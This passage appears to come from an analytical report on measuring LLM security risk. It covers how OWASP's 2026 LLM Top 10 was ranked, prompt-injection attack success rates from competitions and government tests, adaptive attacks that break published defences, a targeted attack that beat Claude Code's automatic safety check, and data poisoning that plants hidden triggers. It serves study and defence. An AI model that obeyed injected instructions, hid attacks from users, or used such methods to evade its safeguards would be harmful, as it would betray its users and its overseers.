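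Many of these "incidents" may never have harmed anyone, because an entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw that somebody found, whether or not an attacker ever used it. "Records" is a safer word because it covers both these flaws and the events described in harm databases.

The expert vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident records for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want a single noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the records differed widely.

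OWASP's press release mentions contributions from hundreds of experts, but neither it nor the detailed account in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the number of voters, the classifiers' error rate or the formula that put votes and records on a common scale. The error rate matters most for small categories. If the classifiers wrongly filed 5 percent of 2,000 misinformation records under prompt injection, the 100 extra records would enlarge a prompt injection category of 200 by half.

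### Changes since 2025

Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, traced the entries back through the two earlier lists, where some had different names or a narrower scope.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | 2023 rank | Places gained or lost since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | +3 |
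| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 | +4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 | +2 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | – | −1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | – | −1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2 | −5 |

*Unbounded consumption* lets an attacker overload a service or run up its owner's bill. *Misinformation* is false output that a person or another program relies on. *Hidden context exposure* is a leak of material that users shouldn't see, such as the developer's instructions and the descriptions of an agent's tools. *Vector and embedding weaknesses* affect the search that selects documents for a prompt. *Improper output handling* means that a program uses a model's output without checking it.

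Improper output handling fell furthest and unbounded consumption rose furthest. Excessive agency gained only three places, although Invicti calls its rise the biggest climb on the list.

The new data may not explain all this movement, because a reshuffle of this size seems normal for the list. The eight entries that appear in all three lists moved 18 places in total between 2023 and 2025, when OWASP ranked by judgement alone, and 16 places between 2025 and 2026. The comparison is rough, because OWASP also added two entries and removed two in 2025, which pushed others up or down. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by a company that sells software-security tools, attributes the largest climb, that of unbounded consumption, to the vote.

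A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking. In 2026 OWASP widened the entry for improper output handling to include, among other things, insecure code written by AI assistants, but the entry still ranked last. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent.

The records clearly affected the ranking of misinformation. It was near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records, the widest gap on the list. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on records alone. OWASP must therefore have sorted the records into at least 11 categories, so prompt injection's rank in the records also depends on how finely OWASP divided the others. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and the records.

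### The effect of the weights

An invented example with five entries shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of one quarter. The entry with the most votes gets a vote score of 100, the entry with the most records gets a record score of 100, and the other scores are in proportion.

| Entry | Vote score | Records | Record score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 1,600 | 80 |
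| Excessive agency | 60 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Supply chain | 50 | 600 | 30 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 2,000 | 100 |

If *V* is the vote score, *R* the record score and *w* the weight of the records, the combined score is

$$Score = (1 - w) \times V + w \times R$$

With a weight of one quarter, prompt injection gets 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5 and misinformation gets 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 100 = 47.5. Other weights give these ranks:

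| Entry | 0% records | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Misinformation moves above supply chain at a weight of about 22 percent, and prompt injection loses first place at 30 percent. The committee could have justified a weight of 20 or 35 percent equally well, and either would have changed the published list.

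Excessive agency has the same score at every weight because its vote and record scores are equal. Its two scores were probably also close in the real ranking. If so, it would have climbed to around third place on votes alone. The agreement between the scores makes its rank more credible, but the new method is unlikely to be the main reason it climbed.

The published order also narrows down OWASP's formula. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and 11th at best in the records, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Under that average, sensitive information disclosure would have finished ahead if it ranked second or third in both. It finished behind, so OWASP probably combined scores rather than ranks, since scores reflect the size of a lead, and prompt injection probably won the vote by a wide margin.

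Each category's record score depends on how many records the largest category has, so excluding records from one category can change another's score. Suppose that 1,700 of the 2,000 hypothetical misinformation records involve no attack, and that OWASP excludes them. Misinformation returns to fifth place, as expected. But sensitive information disclosure now has the most records, so its record score rises from 80 to 100 and prompt injection's lead over it shrinks from 5 points to 0.6, which is nearly enough to change first place.

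### OWASP's explanation for the low count

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt-injection records to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", according to the passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. On this view, organisations should keep spending heavily on defence, because that spending is what keeps the count low.

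This may be true, but the count can't confirm it. In a database of harmful events, the number of records *N* depends on the number of attacks *A*, the share *s* that succeed, the share *r* of successes that become public, and the share *f* of public cases that someone files under the right category:

$$N = A \times s \times r \times f$$

A low value for any of the three shares can produce the same result, as these invented figures show:

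| Reason for the low count | Attacks | Succeed | Become public | Filed under prompt injection | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defences | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | 50% | 200 |
| Little reporting | 100,000 | 20% | 2% | 50% | 200 |
| Filing under another category | 100,000 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 200 |

With good defences there are 2,000 successful attacks, and in the other two cases there are 20,000. Invicti concludes from the low count that the defences are working, which would be right only in the first case.

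The defence effect is least convincing for records from vulnerability databases. A vulnerability record doesn't require a successful attack, and defenders find many of the vulnerabilities, as at GitLab. Cross-site scripting still leads the CWE Top 25 by a wide margin, although developers have been fighting it for decades. Good defences reduce the number of records if they keep vulnerabilities out of products, but a determined search for vulnerabilities usually increases it.

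Wilson's comments don't fit the explanation very well either. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that people now see prompt injection as unavoidable, like death and taxes. OWASP's main advice to developers is to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks.

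Both positions can be right if the defences work mostly by limiting damage. An agent that can read only one customer's file may follow a malicious instruction without causing an incident anyone would report. In that case, prompt injection still succeeds often, but few incidents are reported because the agent's permissions limit the harm.

Attacks that hide instructions in images, audio and video could help show whether defences are keeping the incident count low, since Invicti describes this kind of injection as mostly undefended. If they are, successful attacks through these channels should become relatively common in the records once attackers use them in earnest. If such attacks stay just as rare, defence is probably not the main reason for the low count.

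### Records filed under the consequence

Someone who reports a data leak may not know that a sentence in an e-mail caused it, because finding the cause takes logs, access to the system and some expertise. If the report omits the cause, a classifier can't recover it later and is likely to label the incident as sensitive information disclosure.

OWASP's own diagram of the ten entries makes this plausible. The Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes it as a set of concentric rings, with the ways into a system on the outside and the impacts at the centre. Between them are four amplifiers, which turn a small problem into a large one: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Attacks usually move inwards, so one attack can involve prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information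 disclosure in turn, and somebody has to decide which entry to count it under.

That decision can easily determine the ranking. If half of the invented records for sensitive information disclosure and half of those for excessive agency began with a prompt injection, filing the same incidents by their starting point would raise prompt injection from 200 records to 1,600 and move it from last place to second on records alone.

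OWASP has sometimes put one incident under several categories. The website Claw Times describes an OWASP round-up of eight incidents from early 2026, including a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The attackers had used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. OWASP put the breach under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and at least one category from its separate list for agents. The attackers misused AI, but the systems they broke into may not have contained any, so it's unclear which weakness in which AI product the breach should count towards.

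Supply-chain attacks also lead to further damage, so filing incidents by consequence should reduce their count too. The effect may be smaller, because a malicious package or model file often remains available for inspection, while an instruction that an assistant read once and acted on may leave only a line in a private log.

### Errors without attackers

False output is often easier to notice than a prompt injection. When a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, the judge finds out, the court publishes its decision and journalists write about it. Databases of AI harm draw on public reports like these, and such a case qualifies as an entry even though nobody attacked the chatbot.

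This probably accounts for some of the gap between the records and the vote. Mend.io suggests that practitioners think of attackers when they vote, and that the records show the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The claim about voters is plausible, since security specialists work mostly on defending against attackers. But a count of records can't show which failures were most expensive, because it measures only how often they happened.

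Invicti thinks instead that practitioners are judging misinformation by how people used language models in the past. A wrong answer in a chat window misleads one reader, but an agent may act on its own wrong answer before anyone reads it. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer wastes three hours on it. Hardly anyone would report that to a public database, so the records may understate misinformation too.

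A ranking of security weaknesses needs to include only errors that an attacker could cause or exploit. These include a coding assistant's recommendations of non-existent packages, because an attacker can publish malicious packages under the invented names, but normally not a wrong date in a history essay. If most of the misinformation records are errors like the wrong date, their high count is a good reason to improve the models but does little to justify moving misinformation up a security list.

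### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to different expectations about data that somebody has or could collect:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Good defences | Many attempts and few successes, with more successes against poorly defended products | Vendors' logs of blocked and successful attacks |
| Little reporting | Far more cases in private files than in public ones | Bug-bounty reports, insurance claims, confidential reports to authorities |
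| Filing by consequence | Prompt injections at the start of many leaks and harmful actions | A second reading of OWASP's records |
| Errors without attackers | A much lower rank for misinformation when only attacks count | Separate rankings for the vulnerability databases and the harm database |

OWASP could do the second reading with the records it already has. Two people could take a random sample of 300 records from outside the prompt-injection category and note how each case began, what it led to and whether there was an attacker. From that sample, OWASP could estimate the share that began with a prompt injection to within about six percentage points. Some records would be too brief to classify, and it would be useful to count those too.

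Reporting may improve in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of an actively exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The hardest AI security problems...* However, the law governs products, not how companies deploy agents. If a prompt injection does damage because a company gave its assistant too many permissions, the manufacturer may have nothing to report.

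### What a vote can measure

Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data show what has caused harm. If so, the combined score mixes measurements of two different things, and it's hard to say what it estimates. Publishing the vote and the incident data in separate columns would let readers use whichever one is relevant to them.

Experts' worries can still be useful information. When OWASP was preparing its second edition in 2024, the project surveyed practitioners about emerging risks that might not yet appear in its data, according to an interview with Wilson reposted by Malware News. Someone who tests AI products every week may see a new problem a year before there are enough public cases to count. Voters can also consider how severe a problem is, which a count of records doesn't measure.

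OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications shows the advantage more clearly. More than 100 experts worked on it, according to AI Era's *OWASP*, and it came out in December 2025, eight months before OWASP first used incident data in the LLM ranking. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes three of its entries: cascading failures, in which one bad decision spreads through connected agents; human-agent trust exploitation, in which an agent controls what a person sees before approving an action; and rogue agents, which operate outside policy while appearing legitimate. If OWASP waited for thousands of public records of these problems, its ranking would come too late to help anyone design an agent.

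The two lists also overlap. The LLM list covers models used as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers models that use tools, keep memories and act. Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between them. The MoviePilot vulnerability, which let instructions on a web page make an agent run commands, could be classified as prompt injection or excessive agency on the LLM list, or as tool misuse on the agentic list. Experts can vote for a risk on both lists without a problem, but anyone counting incident records has to avoid counting the same case twice.

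A vote is a much weaker guide to how common a weakness is. Most voters see only their own organisation's systems and whatever others publish, and they all read the same reports, including last year's Top 10. Their mistakes are therefore likely to resemble one another. If *n* voters make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent voters:

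$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, 400 voters are equivalent to about 3.3 independent voters, and ten times as many would hardly change that. The correlation here is invented, and nobody can calculate the real one without knowing the right answer, but hundreds of experts may amount to far fewer independent opinions.

Voters may also have an interest in the result. Constantin points out that Wilson is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Wilson has argued since the release that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. Several companies that sponsor the project sell protection for AI agents. Such interests don't make the ranking wrong, and people who sell defences often know the attacks well. A breakdown of the votes by occupation would help readers check whether vendors and their customers rank the risks differently.

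An overall rank also hides disagreement about what to do. Two voters who both consider agents dangerous could give excessive agency the same rank and then build systems that allow agents very different amounts of freedom. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubts the entry's ranking because an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. Most of the others quoted in the article want to restrict what agents can reach.

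OWASP has better data for conventional web applications. Its separate Top 10 for those draws on contributed data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan. When contributors report how many applications they tested for a weakness, OWASP can calculate the share that had it, which it can't do from votes or incident records.

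## Attack experiments: how easily each weakness is exploited

Researchers can attack AI systems in tests and count how often they succeed. This is a more direct measure of how much work an attack takes, which votes and incident records don't show.

In conventional software, an attack usually works every time or not at all. For example, the SQL fragment that opens the web shop's database always works in version 4.1 and never in version 4.2. CVSS therefore rates ease of exploitation by the conditions an attacker must meet and has no field for the probability of success. Some software exploits are unreliable too, such as those that depend on exact timing, but they are exceptions.

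A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same e-mail with hidden instructions may work against an assistant on one attempt and fail on the next. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. Researchers therefore report an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal.

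### Repeated attempts

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which included tests of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as an office workspace and a bank. Some of the data they read contained malicious instructions, and an attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 percent with a single attempt and 80 percent with 25 attempts at each attack.

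If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, as in the earlier e-mail filter example.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for testing this formula. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, one strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. The formula predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.953^10 = 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100; the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. VentureBeat reports similar data for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests).

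| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, probably because each one-attempt rate is an average over cases of very different difficulty. Suppose that every attempt fails in 37 percent of the cases in the Opus 4.5 benchmark, and that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in the rest. The average success rate is then 0.63 × 7.5 = 4.7 percent for one attempt, 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) = 34 percent for ten, and 63 percent for 100. These results are very close to the published figures, although the assumptions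 were chosen to match two of the three. Attacks might also succeed in some of the 37 percent after a thousand attempts.

Attack success varied a lot across CAISI's five tasks. The attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, but seldom got it to steal a large amount of the user's data. Success against Opus 4.6 varied even more between products. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

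The formula can also give too low a figure, because *p* rises when attackers learn from their failures.

### Rates from public competitions

The largest prompt-injection experiments are public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 got an agent to break its rules.

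Those totals give a success rate of 3.4 percent, but the researchers report an average of 12.7 percent. Much of the difference is probably because they divide successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several prompts.

The average was 5.7 percent when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 27.1 percent when the instructions arrived in outside data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's more recent tests of GPT-5.6. A ranking that puts all prompt injection in one class would hide this difference.

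Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single query produced a violation for 20 to 60 percent of the harmful behaviours they tested, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100 percent for most models.

Gray Swan also ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, where success rates were much lower, from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. CAISI and several companies whose models were tested helped to analyse the data. All the malicious instructions were in outside data, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from the user. The lower rates don't necessarily mean that models had improved, because the scenarios and the definition of success had also changed.

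Even for one model, the rate depends heavily on what the researchers count. These figures are all for Claude Opus 4.5:

| What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Attempts with attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
| Competition scenarios in which any attack succeeded | 35% |
| Cases in Gray Swan's benchmark with a success within 100 attempts | 63% |

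The 0.5 percent figure includes every failed experiment by every beginner, while the 35 percent figure reflects the combined best efforts of all the participants. A ranking that used the first kind of figure for one weakness and the second kind for another would mostly reflect differences in test design.

Large numbers of attempts can also be less informative than they seem. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their benchmark but kept near-copies, including 63 successful attacks by one participant that differed only slightly and together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

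When an experiment involves millions of attempts, another model usually judges whether each attack succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, whose tests of defences are described below, found that such judges can be fooled, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence made hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts on three Claude models and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

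Misjudgements distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If 500 of 100,000 attempts succeed and a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of the failures, the count includes 995 false successes. The measured rate is then 1.5 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Many tests use a fixed set of known attacks. Developers can train a model to resist these, so a low success rate may be a poor guide to how the model would handle new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11 percent of the time in CAISI's test. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to design new attacks for this model and tried these attacks on the remaining tasks. The strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings,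 although they were not designed for those settings.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, extra training, filters and hidden checks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used *adaptive* attacks, tailored to each defence, and most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time.

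Adaptive attacks succeeded over 95 percent of the time against two prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while known attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. The filter PIGuard was somewhat more resistant, with adaptive attacks succeeding 71 percent of the time.

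Attackers did better when they knew how the defence worked, but they often succeeded without knowing. Against MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions, an automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about the defence and 95 percent with full information. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants in a human contest together succeeded in all of them. The contest had more than 500 participants, so this doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program.

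The experiment shows that the defences can fail, but not that they are easy to break. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. Some automated methods need many queries, and they cite one that uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A weakness that takes that much searching to reach a 95 percent success rate is much harder to exploit than one where 95 percent of attacks succeed with the first e-mail.

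Recent models resist attacks much better in published tests. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. The summary also reports that in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

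If none of *n* independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a rate that high would produce *n* failures in a row about 5 percent of the time. For 129 scenarios with one attempt each, that limit is 2.3 percent.

When no attack in a test succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate applies only to attacks like those tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Even if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, rather than all 720 runs, the upper limit is about 4 percent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a different, targeted attack, which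 succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. The firm's result may still be accurate for the attacks it ran.

### Laboratory attackers and real ones

These experiments arguably make the attacker's job too easy. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed could read the conversation before they wrote an attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and saw how it responded. A criminal may have to guess which tools a company's assistant can use, and may never learn why an attack failed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

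Contestants win prizes for fooling a model, but real attackers can use other methods. A thief who wants customer data can use a stolen password or an unpatched server if that is easier. The attacks on AI products that led to entries in the KEV catalog mostly exploited ordinary software weaknesses.

Attacks that rarely succeed can still do a lot of damage at scale. If attackers send 100,000 malicious e-mails to AI assistants and the success rate in real conditions is a tenth of the 0.5 percent measured for Opus 4.5, 50 e-mails still succeed.

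Attackers can also recreate some laboratory conditions. They can often buy the same assistant, practise on their own account and send the victim only what worked. If they can't get the same model, they can practise on another one. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in 44 to 81 percent of attempts, although attacks developed on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

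Laboratory attackers also have some disadvantages. The competition lasted three weeks and allowed only one turn, while a real attacker could spend months on a valuable target and send follow-up messages. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools to inject instructions through outside content. The security company Penligent cites OpenAI guidance from March 2026 that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than crude commands to ignore instructions. A fixed test full of crude commands could therefore underestimate the danger.

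Laboratory success rates seem useful for comparing products under the same conditions but poor for predicting incidents, because they help estimate what share of attacks would succeed but not how many attacks people will make.

### Poisoning, extraction and other attacks

Researchers measure prompt injection by its success rate, though these rates are hard to compare. They often measure other attacks in different units because the attacker faces a different obstacle.

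Researchers measure the difficulty of data poisoning by how many malicious documents an attacker must get into the training data. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. The number of documents needed to plant a hidden trigger stayed almost constant, and 250 were enough for every size of model. If the attacker had needed a fixed percentage, the largest dataset would have required about 43 times as many documents as the smallest.

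This makes poisoning large models look easier than people had thought. But an attacker still has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the developer may notice the trigger before release.

For model extraction, researchers count the queries an attacker makes or the dollars the attacker spends. Either figure needs to be reported with how closely the copy matches the original. Suppose a copy that agrees with the original on 85 percent of inputs takes 50,000 queries and costs $500, while one that agrees on 95 percent takes 500,000 queries and costs $5,000. Without the agreement rate, a report could correctly give either amount as the cost of extraction.

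For altered images (*adversarial examples*), researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change each pixel. A common limit is 8 steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice. Researchers then measure the share of images for which some permitted change fools the classifier. A higher limit produces a higher success rate, so each number means little without the other. Stickers on a stop sign need a different kind of limit, because they change a small area a lot.

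Research on adversarial examples also has a longer history of failed defences. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken defences published at leading conferences. Programs that need little computing find these attacks much better than people can. With language models, skilled people still routinely beat the automated methods, so attackers often depend more on labour than on computing.

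*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data had the same illness. Researchers report the share of true members that an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) at a low rate of false accusations (the false-positive rate). Average accuracy can be misleading here, as an invented example with 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members shows:

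| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 60% |
| B | 5% | 0.01% | 50 | about 10 | 52.5% |

Attack B does more harm to privacy than Attack A, even though its average accuracy is lower and it finds far fewer members. About five in six of the people Attack B flags were in the data, compared with almost none of those Attack A flags.

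The attacks also require different kinds of access. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which sometimes include the model's probability for each possible answer.

| Attack | Usual unit | Typical access | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Success rate after a number of attempts | Text that the model will read | Skilled labour, or queries for an automated search |
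| Data poisoning | Number of poisoned documents | A source of training data | Placing the documents and waiting for the model's release |
| Model extraction | Queries or dollars for a copy of a given quality | Black box | Fees for queries and training the copy |
| Adversarial examples | Success rate at a given size of change | White box, or black box with more queries | Computing, and access to the input |
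| Membership inference | True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate | Black box, often with probabilities | Queries, similar data and models for comparison |

### Cost as a common scale

Money is the most obvious common unit. Suppose that an attack costs *F* to prepare and *c* per attempt, and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, so the expected cost of *n* successes is

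$$Cost = F + \frac{n \times c}{p}$$

Suppose an attacker wants AI assistants to leak customer records. A prompt injection costs $1,000 to develop and 10 cents per attempt, and it succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. Poisoning the model costs $5,000 up front and 10 cents per attempt, and it succeeds 50 percent of the time.

| Stated goal | Cost by prompt injection | Cost by poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| One record | $1,020 | about $5,000 |
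| 100 records | $3,000 | $5,020 |
| 1,000 records | $21,000 | $5,200 |

Which attack is cheaper changes at about 200 records, so a weakness doesn't have one cost, and the goal has to be defined by how much the attacker wants as well as what. Some weaknesses can't be compared by cost because they can't serve the same goal. Membership inference, for example, can reveal that a person was in a dataset, but it can't make an assistant send an e-mail.

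The formula also fails when attacks never succeed against some targets. If *p* is zero for even one target, the average cost across all of them is infinite. The share of targets that can be breached within a given budget is a more useful measure. Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 are close to this, but they count attempts instead of dollars. Attacks succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. Under the simple model that fitted those figures, attacks would succeed in half the cases after about 20 attempts.

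The dollar cost of an attack is harder to estimate than the number of attempts. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had a prize pool of $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, a successful attack cost about $29 against Opus 4.5 and $1.70 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These estimates are probably much too low for a professional, because many participants presumably won little or nothing and took part for fun or practice. They also leave out the consequences of being caught, which no competitor faced.

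Once an attack has been published, others can copy it with almost no effort, even if the first attacker needed weeks of work or 256,000 queries. An estimate of the effort required should therefore state whether the attacker starts from scratch, and which version of the model and its defences the attacker faces.

It therefore seems impossible to give an exact dollar figure for every weakness. For attacks with the same goal and similar access, it seems feasible to use bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as $100 to $1,000. To place an attack in a band, researchers would have to publish how many queries, hours of work and how much computing it took, including failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues leave for future work the question of how efficiently their strong attacks could be carried out.

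## Severity scores: how impact is measured

The cost of an attack is a poor guide to the damage it does. A prompt injection that costs a dollar might only change a chatbot's tone, or it might empty a customer database. The CWE Top 25 averages CVSS scores to get its severity term, so a similar ranking for machine learning would depend on how well CVSS measures the damage from AI flaws.

### The CVSS 3.1 base score

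To calculate a base score, the scorer makes eight choices, and CVSS turns each of them except scope into a number.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where an attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether conditions outside the attacker's control must hold | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
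| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches beyond the part of the system that has the flaw | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness or service is lost | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 for each |

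If the scope is changed, low and high privileges count as 0.68 and 0.50 instead. The first four metrics give the exploitability sub-score:

$$Exploitability = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The last three give a combined impact, which the formula then scales according to scope:

$$ISS = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

$$Impact_{unchanged} = 6.42 \times ISS$$

$$Impact_{changed} = 7.52 \times (ISS - 0.029) - 3.25 \times (ISS - 0.02)^{15}$$

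The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope is changed. CVSS caps it at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero no matter how easy the attack is.

### EchoLeak's two scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a flaw that let a stranger steal data through Copilot by sending an e-mail, a score of 9.3. Microsoft rated the flaw as having network access, low complexity, no privileges required, no user interaction, changed scope, high confidentiality impact, low integrity impact and no availability impact. The combined impact is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, which becomes 4.72 after scaling. Exploitability has its maximum value of 3.89. The sum of these two values times 1.08 is 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3, so the published score is correct for these ratings.

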